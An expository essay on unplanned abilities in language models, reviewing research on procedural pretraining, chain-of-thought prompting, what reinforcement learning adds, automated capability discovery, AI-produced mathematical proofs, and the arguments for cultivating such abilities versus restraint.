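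The boundary between unplanned abilities and those cultivated on purpose isn't sharp. GPT-2's developers chose varied web pages partly to supply demonstrations of tasks they never listed, so they were mildly cultivating abilities. It's also hard to tell how well cultivation works, because researchers usually test a method on skills they picked beforehand. Success on those skills doesn't show that the method would turn up abilities they hadn't thought of.

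### Code and abstract data

Many developers add computer code to the training text, and not only to teach programming. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an established practice and notes the common view that code helps models learn to combine steps and handle nested structure. That view is hard to test with code itself because code comes with comments and documentation in ordinary English. A model that reasons better after training on more code may have learned from those explanations instead of the code's structure.

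Sequences that follow strict rules but have no meaning allow a cleaner test. In one type, the model reads nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ) and predicts each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. In another, it sorts or reverses a string of symbols. Developers train the model on this "procedural" data first and on ordinary text afterwards. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) reports that Michael Hu and colleagues did this in 2025 with a 1-billion-parameter model, which needed 33 percent fewer tokens to reach the same final loss as a model trained without the extra stage.

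Jiang and colleagues began with very small models and simple skills. In one test, the model read 30 labelled values and then had to give the value for one of the labels. Training the model on sequences of brackets beforehand raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent. Other skills benefited from other data. Reversed addition improved after training on a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each new value depends on the neighbouring cells in the previous row. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each sequence, and accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer. So the models must have learned something from the structure of the data, not just started with better-sized parameters.

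The researchers then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Adding procedural data equal to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the training tokens gave better results than ordinary training. Models that started with this data reached the same loss as ordinary training with 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics.

If abilities tend to appear at particular levels of loss, a model that reaches those levels sooner should gain all of them sooner, including the ones nobody has thought of. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on models of 160 million parameters, with mixed results. They trained some models first on brackets and others on patterns from a more complex cellular automaton, then trained all of them on 10 billion tokens of web text. Both kinds of early training lowered the final loss. The models also learned sooner to repeat a phrase from earlier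 in the text, even counting the tokens used in early training. But they didn't consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner. One model that started on automaton patterns learned to work out who receives something, but its counterparts that started on brackets or on ordinary text did not. With only four random seeds, differences like that could easily be due to chance.

These experiments suggest that a lower loss doesn't advance every ability equally. They also fit the idea that learning where to attend is a bottleneck, since practice with brackets largely trains a model to find the right earlier token. But the researchers had chosen in advance which skills to measure.

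### Letting a model design the data

People designed all the abstract data described so far, but Gu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, improve such data. Claude wrote a program that generated training sequences. The researchers trained a small network on these sequences, trained a copy of it further on a real dataset, and measured how well the copy predicted unseen text. They gave Claude the result, and it rewrote the program. If the new version did at least as well as the best so far, the researchers kept it and continued training the same network instead of starting again. They had a finished program after ten rounds.

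Networks trained on data from the finished programs needed 9 to 33 percent fewer steps on the real dataset to match those trained on hand-designed data. Random changes to Claude's first program didn't work as well as Claude's own changes, so the feedback seems to have helped. But the advantage over other artificial data shrank with more training on the real dataset. On one collection of Python code, data from the search gave no advantage over skipping artificial data. The networks had only 690,000 parameters, so it's hard to know whether these results apply to large models.

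The most relevant result for cultivation is that the programs also helped with datasets they were not designed for. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, data from a search that never used the puzzle was as useful as data from a search that did. Abstract data can therefore prepare a network for a task that played no part in the search. The network still had to train on 10,000 Blocksworld problems afterwards, so the abstract data had made it readier to learn the task but had not yet given it the ability. Abstract data probably makes unforeseen abilities easier to produce, but there is little evidence that it produces ones that ordinary training on more text would not.

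### Asking for the steps

Changing the prompt can reveal an ability without any further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes worked examples that show the steps as well as the answers. A model that imitates these examples might work out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. Without the steps, it would have to do the whole calculation internally before writing the answer.

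Researchers discovered this technique in existing models, but it didn't work on all of them. In Wei and colleagues' results, it helped LaMDA with maths word problems only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute or more. A researcher who had tried it only on a small model would have concluded that it was useless. Useful techniques may therefore go unnoticed if the people looking for them can't afford to experiment on the largest models. Developers have since trained models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters to reason in steps, so the threshold wasn't permanent.

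Chain-of-thought prompting probably helps researchers find more unforeseen abilities, because the same style of prompt can help with many kinds of multi-step problem, including ones its discoverers never tried. Someone still has to think of each problem and check whether the model can now solve it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning is much more disputed. In the common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts whose final answers score above the average for that problem. This usually raises accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether the model has gained an ability or only become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

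Much of the dispute depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester generates n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, and works out how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 20 percent. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, 56 contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent.

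The choice of k can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on a test in one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance on 70 percent of the problems and no chance on the others:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 32 | 81% | 70% |
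| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 30 percent of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On a set of competition problems, the base model could, with enough attempts, solve almost every problem the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

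They also measured the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions. This was about the same as for the base model's own more typical solutions, which supports the conclusion, but they checked only two problems.

### Lucky guesses and better formatting

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

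Because of this danger, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school maths problems they checked, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out an unclear case.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions by having another AI model judge the reasoning several times. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the base model's training data predates that exam.

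Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even when nobody checks the steps. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 20 percent of the time. If a fifth of the attempts are sound, the average score is 0.34. Sound attempts score 0.56 above that on average and unsound ones 0.14 below it, so training favours sound reasoning.

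This is good evidence that guessing inflated the base models' scores on the AIME, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities in general. Wen and colleagues compared only one pair of models, which differed little on two easier tests, and found no improvement on Minerva. Guessing can't easily explain why Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of checks. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a programming test, so the programming results conflict too.

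Some of the improvement from a short period of reinforcement learning is better formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that the internal changes mostly affected how it set out its work, such as where it started a new step and how it marked its final answer. When they strengthened the same internal features in the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5 to 19 percent, slightly higher than after reinforcement learning. Much longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy from 30 to 41 percent when formatting was ignored.

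Another test used 29 school maths problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the problems were fairly easy, and the base model solved them on a single attempt 23.5 percent of the time on average.

### Choosing a strategy or finding a new one

It's hard to tell whether a strategy is new to a model when nobody knows everything in its training text. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) therefore invented a kind of arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. Each problem gave either the starting value or the result, and the model had to find the other. They taught some copies of a small model to work forwards from the start, some to work backwards from the end, and some to pick one of the two at random. All three kinds began with about 80 percent accuracy on short problems.

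After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies that knew both strategies had learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95 percent. The copies that knew only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60 percent, and those that knew only the backward one at about 50 percent. None of the copies that knew one strategy invented the other, but they did get better at the one they had, which shows that reinforcement learning can improve a skill as well as select it.

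This experiment is some of the clearest evidence for Yue and colleagues' view because the researchers controlled which strategies the models had learned for these problems, though it covers only one small model and one type of puzzle. It also suggests that abilities can be cultivated by teaching a model several ways of doing something before reinforcement learning begins.

### Problems that a model never solves

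Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems a model can't solve at all. If every attempt in a group fails, none scores above the group's average, so training doesn't favour any attempt over the others. Researchers have found ways around this, but they all involve extra help.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to teach a model to solve puzzles. They adapted the puzzles from Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each, and it learned nothing when rewarded only for complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded it for each check its program passed, and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions once it had begun to make progress. For about 450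 more training steps, it still solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly climbed, and it eventually solved all of them.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing successes more common. The puzzle language was new, and the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to complete success. It had surely learned some relevant programming skills beforehand, and 128 attempts are too few to rule out a very rare success. But saying the model could already do this means little if nobody could have drawn the ability out in practice.

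Other researchers showed models some solutions before reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four changes in sequence to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, their accuracy stayed below 3 percent. Ordinary training on worked examples of combined changes raised it to between 40 and 48 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50 and 61 percent, so most of the gain came from the examples.

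In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose just 20 problems that a model could barely solve or not solve at all, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

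Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions, lets the model solve problems that its base model can't. Distillation is useful for improving a small model, but less useful for finding abilities that no model has yet, because the stronger model must already have them.

### Whether separate skills combine

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new combined abilities by making each step more reliable. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million, and needs roughly 117,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training raises its success at each step to 90 percent, it completes the task 35 percent of the time. Whether the original model already had the ability depends largely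 on whether such rare success counts as having it.

If models freely combined the skills they were trained on, training a few skills could produce many unplanned abilities. The evidence so far is discouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill alone but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on single operations didn't reliably help with tasks that combined them. Practice on the combined tasks helped much more and mostly preserved or improved the single skills, but the ability to combine those skills is then planned, because someone has to choose the combination first.

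Sun and colleagues had better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising two skills separately, their models could often combine them. The models did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution, and *OMEGA* reports near-zero accuracy on most such problems.

Reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that the experimenter had in mind, because someone has to supply problems and a way to check the answers. It may still produce unforeseen abilities when the training is broad enough. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is the best candidate for such an ability, if Anthropic is right that it came from general improvements. We can't tell from the experiments here how often that happens, because they used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually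 take models beyond what their base models can do.

### Having one model test another

Automated capability discovery is a more direct way to find abilities nobody has thought to test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model invent tests for another, or for itself. In each round, the testing model received some earlier tasks, wrote a new type of task with instructions and a scoring method, and adjusted the difficulty based on the tested model's results. It then compared the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discarded it if it wasn't interestingly different.

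GPT-4o tested itself for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks, ranging from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts, for about ten cents each. It solved one of them, a logic riddle with 17 clues that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed at some very simple tasks, such as doing three sums in a row. About 20 percent of its proposals were still new at the end, so it hadn't run out of new tasks to propose.

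The number of tasks found depends on the tester as well as the model being tested. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tests instead, it came up with 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, many of them more unusual. Several testers would therefore probably find more. A task only had to differ from earlier ones in the search to count as new. The 1,330 tasks include failures, and many cover familiar skills such as fixing code. The researchers didn't count how many of the successes were previously unknown abilities.

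Human reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though the scoring was slightly generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks. This lower reliability is a serious weakness because a surprising ability is quite likely to show up on a hard task.

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from descriptions of its sides. The front view seems to be a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, 7 in total, but the side view is only 5 units high, so it appears that no object could match both. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which doesn't match the description because it would look like a plain triangle from the front.

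Even so, this is the most likely of these methods to find an ability its user hadn't imagined, because the user doesn't have to name a task. The testing model still has to generate the task, and someone or something has to recognise a correct answer. Lu and colleagues used only text tasks that the tested model could answer in a single reply, so a search like theirs would have missed an ability like Mythos Preview's, which involved running programs and trying one approach after another for hours.

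## The argument for treating unplanned abilities as a research resource

Searching a model for unknown abilities takes time and money, and people who think it is worthwhile may have either of two uses in mind. Unplanned abilities can lead to new tools for science and engineering, as GPT-3's rudimentary programming did when it encouraged OpenAI to build Codex. Researchers can also study them to understand how models learn, and even an ability with no practical use can be very informative. Hardly anyone needs a model that can continue a repeated string of random tokens, but studying that skill taught researchers a lot about attention.

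Someone looking for a new tool usually wants the strongest model available, but someone studying how abilities arise may prefer a much weaker model with published checkpoints, such as Pythia, OLMo or K2-Horizon.

### The advocates and the argument

Most writers who support part of this case were arguing about something else. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) told AI researchers to stop building their own knowledge into their programs. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern explained why GPT-3 mattered and predicted that increasingly sophisticated behaviour would appear as developers trained larger networks on varied data. Stanley and Lehman argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that ambitious goals are a poor guide to discovery in science, education and almost everything else.

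Wei comes closest to making the whole argument. He claims that emergent abilities are hard to predict from smaller models and that trainers don't specify them. He also claims that nobody knows their full range, because nobody has tested every possible task, and that further scaling should produce more. But he doesn't say that anyone should look for them. He especially wants to predict emergence, because risks can emerge as well as abilities. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than 100 people at Stanford, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) similarly call emergence a source of both "scientific excitement and anxiety".

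None of these writers makes the full case. Reconstructed from their work, it has five premises:

1. General training has produced valuable abilities that nobody specified.
2. Some of these would have cost more to get by aiming at them.
3. More remain to be found.
4. There are ways to produce or find more of them.
5. The gains exceed the costs and dangers.

If all five premises are true, developers and research funders should try to produce unplanned abilities instead of waiting for them to appear. The premise about aiming matters less to people who only want to study such abilities, because training a model for an ability wouldn't show them how it arises unplanned.

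### General training has produced valuable abilities

The best example is in-context learning. According to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), much AI research for two decades went into training networks to do one task each, using labelled examples. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from its prompt, though nobody had trained it to.

Krakauer and colleagues are more sceptical. They contrast language models with quartz, which produces an electric charge when squeezed. Nobody designed quartz to do this, but engineers use this property to keep time. Language models, however, learn from text full of human knowledge, and Krakauer and colleagues think "endless benchmark targeting" has given the models a great deal of capability but not intelligence.

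That is a fair description of how many developers now work, but it doesn't fit GPT-2's ability to translate nearly as well. A model's ability can also be unplanned and useful whether or not it counts as intelligence.

A more practical objection is that the unplanned versions of these abilities were usually too weak to be worth much. GPT-2 was a poor translator, and OpenAI got a good programming assistant only by training for one. But the weak versions were useful because they showed developers which abilities to train for. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits may already have been strong when its developers discovered it, though not everyone would call that skill valuable.

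### Aiming at some of them would have cost more

Sutton is usually cited for the view that aiming directly at an ability is not always the most efficient way to get it. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who built in human knowledge did well for a while, then lost to simpler methods that used more computation. In chess, the methods that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had tried to teach programs how humans understand the game.

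But these successes all came from systems built for a particular task, such as the computer that beat Kasparov at chess. Sutton's examples support using general methods, which isn't the same as training without a specific goal. A developer could follow his advice completely by choosing one task and applying an enormous amount of computation to it.

DeepMind built AlphaFold, the most famous case of aiming at a scientific target, to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It trained the system on shapes that laboratories had already worked out and designed the network with protein geometry in mind. AlphaFold predicted shapes far better than any earlier method or any general language model of the time. Predicting protein shapes had advantages that many scientific problems lack, including a precisely defined task, a large set of known answers and an accepted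 way to score new ones. Aiming at a target looks like the better choice where those advantages exist. AlphaFold's success also depended partly on built-in knowledge, so it fits Sutton's pattern only if more general methods eventually overtake it.

The comparison changes when the cost of one training run covers many abilities. Gwern points out that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go system. OpenAI got passable arithmetic, some translation and many other modest skills, while DeepMind got one superhuman skill. AlphaGo Zero was still the right choice for anyone who wanted a Go champion.

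Training directly for a single named skill often takes fewer resources than general training, as it did with Codex. General training has the advantage when many skills are needed at once, or when nobody knew to train for the skill. It can also reduce the resources needed for targeted training later, as it did for the chess models that learned late to respond to check. Developers mostly combine the two approaches.

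Stanley and Lehman also argue that aiming directly for a goal can fail completely. Suppose a robot has to escape from a maze and gets a reward for moving closer to the exit. If the only way out first leads away from the exit, the robot may stay stuck in a dead end right beside it. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot for doing things it hasn't done before. According to a review of their book on GreaterWrong, novelty search solves such a maze much faster than methods that try to reach the exit. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, concludes more broadly that rewarding novelty is a better way to make progress towards a difficult goal.

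This is a good argument against some targets but an odd one for pretraining, because a language model is trained from beginning to end on a single objective, lower loss, and its other abilities are by-products. The maze experiment better supports searches such as automated capability discovery, which keeps a new task only if it is interestingly different from earlier ones. Even for these searches, a maze is an easy case because it contains a limited number of places to go. A language model can do endless new things, most of them pointless, so the search also needs a way to recognise the interesting ones.

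### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

The mathematical results of 2026 seem to be the natural place to test whether general training can replace aiming. The clearest evidence comes from a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If someone places n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement known before this year was a rescaled square grid, which gives

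n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, so the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its internal models had found arrangements that do this. They have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at the right distance for infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be described using numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model's proof uses more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries produce many more such pairs. Number theorists knew the necessary tools well, but it was a great surprise that they mattered for a question about points on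 a plane.

OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof illustrates a plausible benefit of breadth, since a model trained in two distant fields can connect them. But a system trained on all of mathematics might have made the same connection, and there is no comparison with one that had similar resources. The general-purpose model may still have had mathematical training, since developers routinely include mathematics in post-training.

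OpenAI has said much less about training in its later announcements. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the standard equations, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 copies of a newer internal model worked on the proof together for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. OpenAI doesn't say whether that model's training was general or concentrated on mathematics.

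OpenAI directed the effort deliberately, giving different versions of the question to different groups of agents and passing useful ideas between them. The company had also set the agents some problems it thought were easier, including one about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. This unexpected success influenced OpenAI's decision to move agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes. It is a small example of how surprises can help researchers decide what to try next.

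In October, OpenAI released papers from the same internal model on 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, but again doesn't describe the training. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this computation cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

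It had attempted about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which still seems cheap. At least one result needed a different procedure and probably much more computation. That result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out.

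A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which specifies exactly where the important zeros lie, followed in November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it working with Claude. Anthropic usually describes its models' training only in general terms, so the proof is little evidence about whether general training was enough.

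The May result is therefore the only one of these for which the developer has said plainly that the model wasn't a mathematical specialist. Even in that case, only the theorem was unplanned, because developers have spent years training models to be good at mathematics. These results are strong evidence that a general-purpose model can do important research, but much weaker evidence that valuable abilities appear without anyone aiming for them.

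### More remain to be found

This premise covers two possibilities. Existing models may have abilities nobody has tested, as Wei argues, and future models may have abilities that no current model has. The first possibility is hard to deny because one could invent so many tasks, but an untested ability may be worthless.

Gwern gives the best argument for the second. It uses loss measured in bits per character, with base-2 logarithms and single letters in place of tokens. In his account, a model goes through roughly these stages as it learns English:

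| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter and space is | About 5 |
| Words, plurals and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | Just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | About 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

People predicting text reach about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern put the remaining gap at more than 0.4 bits and argued that it contains everything models still get wrong, such as cause and effect, people's intentions, and whether a character died ten sentences earlier. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses, so a gap of 0.4 bits has room for at least 20 skills as noticeable as using pronouns correctly, and many more that come up less often.

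Room for new skills doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them, and Gwern himself long doubted that it would. A model might use its capacity to absorb more facts, or it might need more text than exists before subtler skills improved its predictions. GPT-3 changed his mind because it kept improving at the expected rate and could learn new tasks from a prompt. In a 2022 follow-up, he wrote that this rate of improvement still hadn't slowed. But he said he didn't know what larger models would learn, and didn't know of anyone who did.

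Past surprises are some reason to expect more, particularly since confident predictions about what AI can't do have often been wrong. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts a dinner in November at which someone asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He told them not to be sure of such things any more, and he woke the next morning to news of the proof.

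But that surprise was about how quickly AI would become good at something people already wanted. The supply of valuable unplanned abilities could shrink even while models improve rapidly, because developers now train for most of the useful skills they can think of. The abilities that still emerge without planning may be mostly ones that few people want, along with some that nobody has thought of.

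Advocates also have to justify spending money in the hope that unpredictable abilities will appear, since developers can plan for the predictable ones. That is hard, though people often pay to look for things they can't name in advance. Astronomers couldn't have listed everything they would discover with a new space telescope, but they had good reason to expect that they would discover something.

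The objection does show that unplanned abilities are an unusual resource. Once someone discovers one, developers can train for it directly instead of depending on luck. Much of an unplanned ability's value may come from showing that a skill is possible.

### There are ways to get more of them

In 2022, Stanford HAI asked whether anything other than scaling could produce unplanned abilities. Training on abstract data, prompting for intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning can help with particular skills, but having one model invent tests for another comes closer to finding unexpected abilities.

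Mathematicians and OpenAI have shown that simply giving a strong model thousands of hard problems and seeing which ones it solves can also work. A success rate of about 9 percent was enough to produce hundreds of results. This works especially well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the other arguments it released and repair 14, so checking takes effort even in mathematics.

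In most sciences, recognising a success takes much more work. If a model proposed thousands of new drugs, a 9 percent success rate would be astonishingly good, but someone would still have to run experiments to find out which drugs worked. Searching widely for unexpected abilities makes more sense when successes are easier to recognise.

### The gains exceed the costs

The gains are hard to value. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, asks of any AI proof whether people have learned something new about the problem from it. For this one, his answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory was much more useful for such questions than anyone had suspected. The Riemann proof is harder to learn from in its present form. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, so mathematicians could confirm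 that the hypothesis was true long before they could understand why.

Practical gains may also come slowly. Leech and colleagues consider the October result about the zeta function unprecedented, but see no practical use for it. That makes the result hard to compare with a targeted project such as AlphaFold, which gave biologists something to use immediately, though it could still be worth a few thousand dollars, or even a few million.

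The cost of studying unplanned abilities depends partly on whether one counts training the model. After GPT-3's release, Gwern estimated that a model using a hundred times as much compute would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project, and thought it strange that researchers considered this unaffordable. Developers have since gone well beyond a hundredfold, but mainly to make products people would pay for, so attributing the whole cost of training to the unplanned abilities would be misleading. Once a model exists, looking for more unplanned abilities can be cheap, as it was with automated capability discovery. But the Navier–Stokes work used at least 6,000 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimated for a typical October result.

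A company searching its own model will also concentrate on abilities it can sell and neglect others. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers to drug companies, which have little reason to develop malaria treatments for people who can't afford them. If unplanned abilities are to be a resource for research in general, other people need to be able to search the models too.

### Who can do the research

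Few institutions can train a frontier model, and general-purpose models tend to concentrate control further. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, warns that a small number of very large models, controlled by few corporations, might replace a great many specialised ones. But researchers can do a lot without training a model themselves, depending on how much access they have:

| What researchers have | What they can do |
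|---|---|
| A finished model they can prompt | Search for abilities nobody has tested |
| Its parameters | Examine how it does a task, or train it further |
| Its checkpoints and training text | See when an ability appeared and what might have taught it |
| Enough compute to train new models | Withhold examples, repeat runs with new seeds and compare sizes |

Outsiders often have none of this for the strongest models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was not publicly available. In October, OpenAI said it was working towards a responsible release. Of the 372 results it published that month, only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders could check the proofs but could learn very little about how the model became able to produce them.

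Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021. They thought researchers could still learn from small models when larger ones differed only in degree. For abilities that appeared only in large models, they wrote, "scale is needed to even ask the right questions." Studying finished models also had limits. Much language research had come to depend on BERT, a Google model they considered a somewhat arbitrary choice, and studying its flaws didn't necessarily show anyone how to build a better one.

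Academic researchers who study how abilities arise can now study many of them properly, a few years after companies first discover them. In-context learning was the field's main example of an ability that needed scale, but researchers can now investigate it in quite small models, and the same is true of arithmetic. The largest training run behind K2-Horizon's public checkpoints used roughly a hundredth of the compute of Grok 4, so it can't show what happens at the frontier, but it was far larger than GPT-3's.

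That delay matters much more to anyone hoping to find new abilities first. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for shared computing, as they paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Volunteers could also combine their computers, as they do in the Folding@home project to simulate proteins. Training a large model that way is harder because the machines have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow connections. A public facility could be useful without matching the largest companies. It could run and test finished models, or repeat medium-sized training runs that no company has a commercial reason to repeat.

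The cost of searching for unplanned abilities is a reason to share the search more widely, but it isn't a decisive reason against searching. Wider access could, however, increase the possible dangers. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish between studying a model and deploying it, and they think researchers might, with caution, learn from models that nobody should release to the public. Whether that would be safe depends on what the models can do and how well their developers can contain them.

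## Dangerous abilities and the case for restraint

The kind of training that taught GPT-2 some French can also teach a model to break into computers. Developers can't choose which unplanned abilities appear, and they may not notice a harmful one until after release. Anyone who tries to produce more unplanned abilities should therefore expect more harmful ones too. This is the main argument for restraint, and a reason to doubt that the benefits of cultivating such abilities outweigh the drawbacks and dangers.

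Useful and harmful abilities are sometimes hard to separate, as with Claude Mythos Preview's skills at fixing and exploiting security flaws. Overlooking a dangerous ability can also be harder to correct than overlooking a useful one, which researchers can still find later. If a company overlooks a dangerous ability and lets people download the model's parameters, nobody can take the copies back.

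Still, the argument doesn't show that dangerous abilities will be as common as useful ones, or that less searching would mean fewer of them. Companies will train large models anyway, and the models' abilities will exist whether or not anyone looks for them. The case against training bigger models in the hope that unplanned abilities will appear is therefore much stronger than the case against searching existing models.

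### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 safety report

The best-known call for restraint is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause. The aim was to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the leading developers didn't pause.

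The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Unplanned abilities make that standard very hard to meet, because nobody can assess the effects of an ability they don't know about. Read strictly, the standard would rule out almost any model larger than today's. But the letter also called for more work on making existing systems interpretable and safe, so someone who studies how arithmetic arises in a small open model could consistently have signed it.

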